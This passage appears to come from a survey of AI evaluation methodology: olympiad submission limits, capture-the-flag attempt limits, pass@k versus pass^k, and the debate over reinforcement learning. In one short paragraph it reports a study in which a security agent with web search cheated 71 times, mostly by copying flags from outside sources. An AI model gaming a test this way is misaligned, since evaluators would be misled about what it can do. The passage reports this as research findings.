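| 2025, live | OpenAI's models | undisclosed | 533.29 | 438.3 |
| 2025, afterward | gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster | 5,000 per subtask | 446.75 | 438.3 |
| 2026, live | Ultra-CC | 1,800 per problem | 535.4 | 361.12 |

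### Benchmarks built from olympiad problems

The olympiad has only six problems a year, which makes it a small benchmark. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 403 problems from 72 contests in 14 informatics olympiads, along with the official tests and the contestants' results. Each model generated eight programs per problem, and the highest-scoring one counted. GPT-5 did best of the 34 models, outperforming 82% of contestants on average and scoring high enough for a gold medal in half of the contests.

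These scores don't measure selection, because the official tests determine which of the eight programs is best. The scores are still fairly conservative by IOI standards. A contestant could submit all eight programs and receive the highest score any of them earned on each subtask, whereas Zou and colleagues count only the best single program.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, has adopted a stricter limit. Its earlier IOI benchmark gave models an interactive grading tool. In the current version, described in *IOI* (2026), a model can compile programs and run the sample tests and any tests it writes, but it can't submit anything for an official score while it works. When it finishes, the grader scores the one program left in its workspace.

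Vals AI does not explain why it made the change. It says it wants to imitate contest conditions as closely as possible, but in this respect the new version is less like the olympiad, where contestants see their scores after every submission. The new version more directly tests whether a model can tell when its own program is good enough.

Vals AI calls the two versions "not comparable" and reports them on separate boards. A model with a grading tool can use the official scores to find mistakes and decide when to stop, while a model without one has to rely on its own tests. The new version also requires all the points to come from one program, so the two Sphinx programs that were worth 71.5 points together would earn 50 at most.

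In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all 18 problems from three olympiads, even under these conditions. The 2026 problems came out after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorized their answers. With one graded program per problem and no official feedback, both models beat the 2026 champion's score by more than 100 points.

### Does an equal submission limit make the contest fair?

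A limit on submissions does not limit how many programs a system can generate. Ultra-CC generated up to 10,800 programs over six problems and used as many as 760 GPUs. To match that output, a contestant would have to write a program every 3.3 seconds for ten hours. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that their result compares whole systems and does not give people and AI equal resources.

The extra samples also raise the score. When Samadi and colleagues increased the number of programs per subtask from 50 to 5,000, their score rose from 332.27 to 446.75 with the same model and submission limit. To get more samples in the live contest, Ficek and colleagues used a compressed model that generated text 3.7 times as fast as the original, even though it scored 52.8% with one sample on the 2025 problems, compared with the original's 59.4%.

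One argument for the limit is that it deliberately tests selection. Generating more programs helps a system little if it can't recognize the good ones. In the experiment by Samadi and colleagues, random selection from 5,000 programs per subtask scored 300.10, less than GenCluster scored with 50. People also discard ideas and run tests before submitting, and neither counts as an attempt. Good selection is also useful outside contests, because someone who needs a working program usually has no official grader to try thousands of candidates on.

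This justifies limiting submissions, but it doesn't make two systems' scores comparable if they generated different numbers of samples. A system can score higher because it writes better programs, chooses better among them or generates more of them. A gold-level score within 50 submissions shows that the whole system, including its hardware, could match medalists under the contest's rules. To attribute the score to the model's reasoning, a reader also needs to know k and the score with random selection.

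Limiting models to one submission also does not equalize how much work they do, because a model can write and discard many drafts before it submits a program. On Vals AI's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon used 8.2 million tokens per problem to get full marks, while GPT-6 Astra used just under 1 million.

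## Agent evaluations: three submissions against hundreds

An agent that can work on a task for hours has time to submit an answer, learn that it is wrong and try again. Security benchmarks commonly end a run at the third wrong answer, while a 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 999 answers per run.

### Three flags per run

By default, the Inspect version of InterCode ends a capture-the-flag challenge when the model submits its third wrong flag. In 2025, Inspect Evals' *Cybench* page listed the same default, along with a limit of 30 messages, for a set of 40 harder challenges from professional-level competitions. The current page covers 39 challenges and no longer lists a setting for attempts. The sample flag task in AISI's guide to Inspect also allows three submissions.

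The original version of Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) was stricter because it ended a run as soon as the model submitted an answer. The paper also reported results for "3 attempts", but these were the best of three separate runs. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the challenges in a single run and 17.5% with the best of three, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% on both measures. The original version also gave credit if the flag appeared in the output of a command, so a model could pass without submitting anything.

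*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on 16 challenges from InterCode and Cybench. Each challenge had 24 versions, the original and 23 others with more confusing code but the same underlying solution. Each configuration attempted every version five times, for a total of 24,960 runs. Each run allowed three flag submissions and 200,000 tokens, and the InterCode challenges also kept their usual message limit.

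The score was the average of all runs, so the repeats made it more precise without giving a model more chances to pass. Counting a challenge as solved if any of the five runs succeeded, as 3CB does with its ten runs, would in effect have allowed 15 flag submissions. In the earlier example, with a 25% chance per attempt, that would raise the success rate from 57.8% to 98.7%.

The limit on flags had little effect on the success rate. Of the failed runs, 97.9% ran out of tokens, 1.1% ended at the third wrong flag and 1% reached the message limit. The success rates in the paper imply about 10,900 failed runs, so the third wrong flag ended only about 120. Even if unlimited flags had turned all of those into successes, the overall success rate would have risen only from 56.4% to 56.9%.

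The token limit had a much larger effect because the altered code took much more work. Honarvar and colleagues had chosen challenges whose original versions models could solve well within 200,000 tokens. In one failed run on an altered version, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a script with a syntax error and tried several other approaches before it got a script to work. By then it had too few tokens left to finish. A higher token limit might have let many such runs succeed, but the researchers didn't test one.

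### What the limit does when nobody can guess the flag

A flag made of 16 random letters and digits has 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, possible values. The chance of guessing it blindly is about 6 in 10²⁹ with three guesses and 2 in 10²⁶ with 999, so luck is negligible under either limit.

The limit matters more once the model knows part of the answer. If it has recovered all but one character, and that character has 16 possible values, three guesses succeed 19% of the time and 16 always succeed. Flags made of ordinary words, like the example flag in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, are also easier to complete from a fragment. With enough attempts, a model can use the checker to finish a solution it couldn't finish by itself.

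A model can also submit a wrong flag by a slip. Flags in InterCode consist of the contest's name followed by text in braces, and a model may submit only the text. In one Cybench challenge, the files given to the model contain a dummy flag, and the real one is on a server. A model that submits the dummy has made a real mistake, but it learns from the rejection that it should keep looking. With a limit of one submission, it fails a challenge it might have solved.

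How much these slips lower a model's score also depends on the software. In April 2026, Inspect Evals switched InterCode to an agent that reminds a stalled model to use the submission tool, and noted that the reminder may lead models to submit earlier. An early submission does little harm when a model has many attempts, but it uses up a third of the allowance when the limit is three.

Another set of challenges had a larger, accidental change in its submission limit. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, which has 13 challenges from Google DeepMind, used its message limit as the limit on flag submissions until a correction on May 1, 2026, lowered the default from 50 to one. The flags are largely random strings, so the lower limit should prevent few lucky guesses, but a model can no longer correct a badly formatted flag.

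Copied flags are a bigger threat to these scores than lucky guesses. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave a security agent a web search tool and tested it on NYU CTF Bench, a set of challenges from past student competitions. Its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In the logs, Lee and colleagues found 71 cases of cheating, and in 63 the agent copied the flag from an outside source. A copied flag is right the first time, so a stricter limit on attempts would not have prevented this.

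### Up to 999 submissions

The AISI study comes close to removing the limit on attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks at a command line
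- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 problems from real software projects
- FrontierMath, with 12 public problems
- HealthBench Hard, with 100 medical conversations that a grading model scores against physicians' criteria
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 expert questions

They left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam to prevent guessing by elimination.

Each model ran ten times on each task, five without feedback and five with it. Without feedback, the model received the same message after every submission, right or wrong, that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told when an answer was wrong, and the run ended at the first right one. On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the model was told its score. In both conditions, the model was also prompted to improve its answer or try a substantially different approach. Token limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million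 per run.

A run also ended if the model made three or more submissions in a row without using another tool and GPT-4o-mini judged them equivalent. On FrontierMath, this rule applied even if the model had done other work between submissions. The reported reasons for stopping account for all the runs without any reaching 999 submissions, so in practice only this rule and the token limits ended runs early. Without feedback, at least 92% of the runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model repeated its answers. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out of tokens.

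The table shows how much the six models' average success rate rose from the first submission to the last, counting a run as successful if any of its answers was right. It also shows how many submissions it took to reach 90% of that gain.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average gain | Submissions for 90% of gain: without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | +6.4 | 3 / 3 |
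| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | +10.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | +14.2 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | +14.4 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | +17.3 | 12 / 13 |

The FrontierMath gain is the least certain. Each of the 12 problems is worth 8.3 percentage points, more than the average gain. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

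Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The published figures imply that about 24% of first submissions were right. Further submissions raised the success rate to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. Successful runs took slightly more submissions on average with feedback than without it, which suggests that feedback kept the models searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

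Some of this gain may still come from eliminating plausible answers, since the right answer can be easy to guess even when no options are listed. The study has no guessing baseline, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Mistakes by the grading model may account for a little more. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and in a check against two stronger models it rejected 22 of 184 correct submissions, or 12%. If it rejected a model's correct answer, the model could reword the answer and get credit the second time. If the same error rate applies to first submissions, this could explain at most about 3 points of the gain. The true effect is probably smaller, because nearly all the errors came from 3 of the 20 questions in the check, and the grader may have rejected the reworded answers too. It accepted only one of 2,186 wrong submissions.

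Feedback significantly improved eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, the gain was +12.4 with feedback and +8.4 without it, but the runs with feedback appear to have started slightly lower. Feedback can't affect a first submission, so that part of the difference is chance. Feedback did help the TerminalBench runs improve sooner, with models needing 5 submissions instead of 14 to reach 90% of the gain.

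With feedback, a limit of three submissions would have kept at least 90% of the gain on three of the five benchmarks. The loss would have been at most 1.6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, but larger on Humanity's Last Exam, where another answer takes little work and the models still benefited from a dozen. Three is a reasonable limit for some agent tasks, but for others it stops the models while further submissions are still helping.

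These results don't show how much a fourth flag submission would help in a security challenge. The study included two sets of security tasks, but AISI had run them only with feedback, and McFadyen and colleagues left them out of the analysis of repeated submissions. All the results come from one simple agent design, and other designs might make better or worse use of extra attempts.

### Credit for an answer the model abandoned

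Suppose a model without feedback submits 12, then 15, and then 18 three times, which ends the run. If the right answer is 15, the main results count the run as a success, even though the model replaced 15 with 18. A user who didn't know the right answer would have taken 18 as the model's answer.

McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback by only their first or last submission, which they say is arguably closer to real use. Success rates fell on most benchmarks. When only the first submission counts, the drop equals the gain without feedback in the table, because that gain came from the later submissions. The drop is 9.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 12.7 on SWE-Bench Pro.

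For the last submission, the paper gives only the direction of the change. It reports no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models reached right answers and kept them. This must refer to last-submission scoring, since scoring the first submission led to a 12.7-point loss. A user would therefore get the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, because the final version of the code is the one that works. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then a worse one.

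On the benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, a run with feedback stops at the first right answer, so the model can't abandon it. Giving credit for a right answer in any submission therefore favors the runs without feedback, and comparing +25.2 with +9.3 understates how much feedback improved the answer a user would end up with on Humanity's Last Exam.

On HealthBench, taking the best of several scores also rewards luck in the grading. This analysis counted a run as a success if its best submission scored at least 0.38. On submissions where two stronger judges agreed, the differences between GPT-4o-mini's scores and theirs had a standard deviation of 0.24, and its scores were too high about as often as too low. Such errors cancel out in an average of scores, but not in a maximum. McFadyen and colleagues' argument that they cancel out, made in a related analysis of separate runs, therefore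 doesn't apply to the best of several scores.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, an answer that deserves 0.30 has a 37% chance of scoring at least 0.38. If the model submits three answers of that quality and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.38 is 75%. Errors on the same conversation tend to be correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but some of the 14-point gain on HealthBench probably comes from grading noise. Noise would also produce good answers followed by worse ones, since a more typical score is likely to follow an unusually lucky one.

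The right scoring rule depends on who will choose among the answers. Giving credit if any submission is correct is reasonable when the user can recognize the right one, for example by running each program. Otherwise it is better to score only the last submission, or the first if the model would normally answer only once. Using a second model to pick the best submission is an intermediate case. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that such a model could recover much of the credit lost by scoring only one submission on some benchmarks.

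### When someone can check the answer

McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where something outside the model can verify its work. Tests can check code, and a proof checker can accept or reject each version of a formal proof. In these cases, a model can make many attempts even if nobody knows the solution in advance.

Even with code, benchmark feedback may be better than what a user has. In SWE-Bench Pro, the feedback showed whether the models had passed the tests that determined their score. Someone with a new bug may have only a few tests, and incorrect code can pass them. The result with feedback is therefore most relevant to projects with thorough tests.

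People who ask an open expert question rarely have a way to check the answer. To tell the model that its first twelve answers to a question from Humanity's Last Exam were wrong, they would already need the answer key. Few users could therefore obtain the largest gain from feedback in the study. Similarly, a researcher with an unsolved problem seldom has a program that can check the answer, as FrontierMath does. But the models' success on FrontierMath did not depend significantly on feedback, so the choice of condition matters less there.

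Security tasks are closer to code, because an attacker could usually see whether they had obtained the data they wanted, even without a benchmark's artificial flag checker. The consequences of failure are less realistic. A wrong flag in a benchmark only uses up an attempt, while a failed action against a real system could alert its defenders. A test that allows hundreds of wrong flags therefore measures whether the model can eventually succeed, but gives little evidence of whether it could do so unnoticed.

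### How much to allow in a safety test

Safety testers often want to know the most a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. A limit that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that underestimating agents matters more as people give them harder tasks and more autonomy. In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown likewise proposes that AI developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic use with large amounts of computation.

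Most of the evidence concerns tokens. In March 2026, AISI reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical security tests allowed. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...*, for about 8% of the security tasks, models succeeded only with more than 10 million tokens. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

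Even these larger limits may be too low. All ten models that AISI tested on its 71 flag challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Their scores at that limit are therefore minimums, and a model that failed a task might have solved it with more tokens.

For random flags, a generous limit on attempts has few disadvantages. It lets models recover from slips, and hardly any blind guesses will succeed. It would be a poor choice for a multiple-choice safety test, where a persistent guesser could appear to have dangerous knowledge. The results from Honarvar and colleagues suggest that testers who can relax only one limit on flag tasks should relax the token limit, since so few runs ended because of a third wrong flag.

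The main practical argument against generous limits is cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, less than $2 each. Five runs at 50 million tokens on each of AISI's 71 challenges could use almost 18 billion tokens for one model. If only governments and large companies can pay for such tests, fewer outsiders can check the results.

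Testing with a very large budget also gives a misleading picture of ordinary use. An office worker who asks for a short program may spend a few cents and try the first answer. For that person, a model that succeeds on the first submission is better than one that succeeds on the thirteenth, even if both would eventually solve the same share of tasks. AISI acknowledges this difference in its security tests, where it sometimes gives models internet access and switches off the filters developers use to block dangerous requests. Those conditions are closer to what a capable attacker might arrange than to what the public gets.

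Tests at low budgets are also useful for safety because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they show what people with few resources could do. A dangerous task that a model can complete for a few dollars is within reach of far more people than one that costs thousands. Tests at the highest budget give some warning of what may become affordable later, since prices per token tend to fall and a result that only a well-funded group can obtain today may come within reach of others.

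A tester who has the resources can use several budgets instead of choosing one. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, considers a plain score sufficient if the tester has spent a reasonable amount and spending more barely changes the score. Otherwise, METR argues that the measure has to take spending into account. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and looks for the point where more computation no longer extends what they can do.

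That point differs by benchmark, and the apparent benefit of a larger budget depends on the starting budget. The Decoder reports that success on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from the upper end of typical budgets to their own limits added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. The two results are compatible because the typical budgets already reached about 7 million and 16 million tokens, respectively. On FrontierMath, where 1 million is typical, ten times as many tokens added 11.7 points, but there were only 12 problems and the models differed widely.

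Readers can take such differences into account only if testers publish their limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including papers, leaderboards and announcements by AI companies, that described how testers had run these benchmarks. Of these, 42 did not give a token limit and 28 did not give the number of submissions allowed per run.

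## Right once in several attempts, or right every time

Extra attempts raise a score when one right answer is enough, but lower it when every answer has to be right, because each attempt is another chance to fail. If a model has per-attempt success probability p on a task, the chance that k independent attempts are all right is pᵏ, and pass^k is the average of pᵏ over the tasks. At p = 0.9, the model has a 99.99% chance of at least one right answer in four attempts and a 66% chance of getting all four right.

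The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. The coin-flip model from earlier (p = 0.5 on every task) scores 87.5% on pass@3 but 12.5% on pass^3, while the all-or-nothing model (p = 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest) scores 50% on both. A programmer whose tests can pick out the right answer would do better with the coin-flip model, while someone who has to use every answer unchecked would do better with the all-or-nothing model, at least after learning which tasks it can do.

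### Four versions of an easy question

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers applied pass^k to questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variants with different names, wording or pictures. The variants require the same skill, though their answers may differ.

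At least one of five models had to fail each original question in four tries, and at least three of four people had to solve it. Reviewers then removed families with ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. Because this process kept only questions that some model had failed, the error rates don't carry over to easy questions in general. However, 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the questions were finished.

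Each model answered every question six times. If cⱼ of the six answers to question j are right, the family's two scores are

family pass@4 = 1 − ∏ C(6 − cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

family pass^4 = ∏ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4),

where ∏ means multiplying together the fractions for the four questions. Both scores imagine drawing four of the six answers to each question, 16 in total. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that they all are. Suppose a model makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a family. The question with the mistake contributes C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so family pass^4 is one third, while family pass@4 is 1.

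| Model | Right on one attempt | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

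The top five models all reach 100% on family pass@4 and average 85.8% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, family pass@4 ranges only from 98.5% to 100%, while family pass^4 ranges from 18.6% to 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, since the models solve nearly every family at least once. But one correct answer per family is a very low bar. A model with a 25% chance of getting each answer right would get at least one of 16 right 99% of the time, and a model can meet this standard without ever answering three of the four versions correctly.

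By contrast, the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra imply that it got 11 of the 544 questions wrong all six times, which accounts for 66 of its 73 wrong answers. More attempts would not have helped on those questions. Mistakes in the reference answers would produce the same pattern. When another model audited the wrong answers of all 18 models, it judged only 3% of them possibly right, but the share could be higher for the best model, which makes few real errors. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

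Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 points on visual ones.

Occasional refusals also sharply reduce a score that requires 16 right answers in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%.

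Nobody measured family pass^4 for people. On the original questions in the final benchmark, a single person working without a calculator or other tools was right 90.8% of the time. At that rate, a person giving 16 independent answers would get them all right 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since their mistakes would cluster on certain questions, but most would fall well short of 100%. The benchmark measures models against perfect consistency, which is a reasonable standard for automated work but a higher one than people meet.

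### Eight attempts at an accountant's task

On harder work, even one success in several attempts is uncommon. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling two sets of accounts. Each model tried each task eight times, and an answer passed only if it met every item on an expert's checklist. The table shows five of the nine models.

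| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% |

If Claude Fable 5 had a 9.5% chance on every task, it would solve 55% of them within eight attempts and practically none eight times in a row. Its real scores are lower on the first measure and higher on the second, so it can do a few of the tasks dependably and most of them not at all. No model fully solved 58% of the tasks in any run. (The authors had deliberately kept the hardest material from a larger pool, so these rates say little about routine bookkeeping.)

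A different model leads on each of the three measures, which Benchek and colleagues take to mean that the measures rank models differently. The evidence for this is weak, because the leader's margin on pass^8, 2.6% to 1.9%, amounts to about one task, and the 95% confidence intervals for the top models overlap almost entirely.

Grading errors also strongly affect pass^8. In a comparison with human experts, the grading model wrongly rejected 2.6% of the checklist items that answers had met. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with ten items would pass 77% of the time, and eight perfect answers would all pass only 13% of the time. The errors probably cluster on a few unclear items, which would make the effect smaller on most tasks, but some of the apparent inconsistency may still come from the grader.

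### Counting tasks by how reliably a model solves them

Pass@k and pass^k each reduce a model's performance to one number. Cover@τ is the share of tasks on which a model's per-attempt success probability is at least τ. Plotting it for every τ from 0 to 1 preserves more detail. The coin-flip model's Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.5 and zero above that, while the all-or-nothing model's is 50% at every τ above zero.

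Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve. For one task, the familiar expression 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is 0 at p = 0 and has a slope of k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, so adding up the slope from 0 to p gives it back:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ dτ.

A task therefore contributes the weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ at every threshold τ that its p reaches, and nothing above that. Averaging over tasks replaces "does this task reach τ?" with the share of tasks that do, which is Cover@τ:

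pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ · Cover@τ dτ.

The weights add up to 1 and are equal at k = 1, so pass@1 is the unweighted area under the curve. As k grows, the weights concentrate near τ = 0. Half of the weight lies below τ = 0.067 at k = 10, below 0.0069 at k = 100 and below 0.0007 at k = 1,000. With a thousand attempts, a task the model solves 1% of the time counts almost as much as one it always solves.

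The same argument shows that pass^k is also an average of Cover@τ, because pᵏ is the integral of kτᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to p. The weights are largest near τ = 1. At k = 8, half of the weight lies above τ = 0.917.

The full curve can distinguish models that score about the same on one attempt. Dragoi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several methods and tested it on mathematics problems that differed from its training material. Two of the methods, GRPO and GSPO, gave pass@1 scores of 17.9% and 18.0%. The GRPO model solved 22.7% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, compared with 20.3% for the GSPO model. When the threshold was raised to four fifths of attempts, the GSPO model led by 15.4% to 12.0%. Before this training, the model solved 14.9% of the problems at the lower threshold and 1.1% at the higher one.

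### When retries help and when they don't

A low score on one attempt is compatible with either kind of curve. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight reasoning models add and multiply numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7. Each model made 32 fresh attempts at each of 50 problems for every combination of operation, base and length.

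DeepSeek-R1-14B got 14% of the six-digit multiplications in base 7 right on the first try and solved 84% of them within 32 attempts. The answers have 11 or 12 digits, so lucky guesses can't explain the rise. If the model had a 14% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved about 99% of them within 32, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others.

The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, started lower on three-digit addition in base 7, at 8%, and reached 98% after 32 attempts. If its average success probability were 8%, independent attempts could bring the score to at most 93%, and only if every problem were equally hard. The true rate was probably higher than 8%, a figure that comes from a single attempt at each of 50 problems, of which the model solved four.

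On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, the same model solved none of the problems, even with 32 attempts. Overall, the models solved every problem in 235 of the 320 combinations of model and task type. They solved all the base-10 additions within 32 attempts but left an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplications unsolved.

A model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed 32 times in a row, since a model with a 9% chance per attempt will do that about 5% of the time. Failing all 32 attempts on each of 50 problems is stronger evidence, because those 1,600 misses put the model's average chance of success per attempt below about 0.2%.

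### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The difference between rare and reliable success is central to a dispute about how reasoning models learn. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

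Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, using the same prompt for both versions. They also tested models on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

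Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model quicker to find solutions it already had and narrows the range of problems it can solve. In one of their training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve.

Guessing is unlikely to explain all of the base models' advantage at large k. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest elementary problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. For harder competition problems, the figure was five of six. These hand-checked samples are small, but the researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. In a reply, Wen and colleagues required sound reasoning as well as a right answer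 and found the trained model ahead again, but they relied on a fallible judge.

Other work looked for problems that only the trained model could solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examined problems that a base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during training, though growing losses on other problems increasingly offset the gain. This result alone is weak evidence of new ability. A problem that a model solves in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of being solved at least once in the next 256 without any training. In a more convincing experiment, training only on problems with no successes in eight tries raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

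Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the curves really cross, requiring statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, one met this standard, but it no longer did after a correction for running several tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. The curves crossed visibly for all four, but three of the crossings could have been noise.

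Token limits were part of the problem. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit on 31% of its answers and its trained version on 12%, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with statistical support at 32,000. Yang then ran four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model.

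| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Crossing supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The base model therefore has an advantage in some cases but not in others, and it is much smaller than the 9 points on Minerva. The ProRL result matters because its developers had argued that long enough training keeps the trained model ahead. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reconciles the two positions with a theorem. The base model must overtake the trained model if the losses from training reach a dense range of very hard problems, and otherwise it doesn't. In terms of Cover@τ, whether it overtakes depends on which model's curve is higher near zero.

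Training seems to make success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes. In Yang's results, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Success rates rose on most hard problems. The loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve but on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer.

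In controlled experiments, Yang trained four models by reinforcement learning and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A model that learned from example solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout, which agrees with the earlier result on distillation. So the finding by Yue and colleagues holds for some small models and training methods but doesn't hold in general. None of these experiments covers the much larger training runs behind current leading models.

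The dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and training raises that to once in two attempts. Pass@1,000 was already 63% before training, so by that measure the model gained little. But a user who asks only once would say the model had learned to solve the problem.

### How much of a difference is noise?

Pass@k gets noisier as k approaches the number of samples n. The usual formula gives a task a score of k/n if exactly one sample is right, and 0 if none is. With eight samples, one lucky answer adds 0.125 to the task's score at k = 1 and a full point at k = 8. Further right answers add nothing at k = 8, so the total is sensitive to tasks where the model barely succeeded. For pass^k, a single failure among otherwise right answers lowers the task's score by the same amount.

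Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose ranking models by a Bayesian estimate of their average success probability instead. Before seeing any answers, their method treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c right answers in N attempts at a question, the estimate for that question is

m = (c + 1) / (N + 2),

and its variance is m(1 − m) / (N + 3). The model's score μ is the average of m over the M questions. Its uncertainty σ is the square root of the summed variances, divided by M.

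The method puts models in exactly the same order as their plain average accuracy, so what it adds is the uncertainty. For two models, the authors compute

z = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

and convert z into the probability that the order is right. A z of 1.645 corresponds to 95%.

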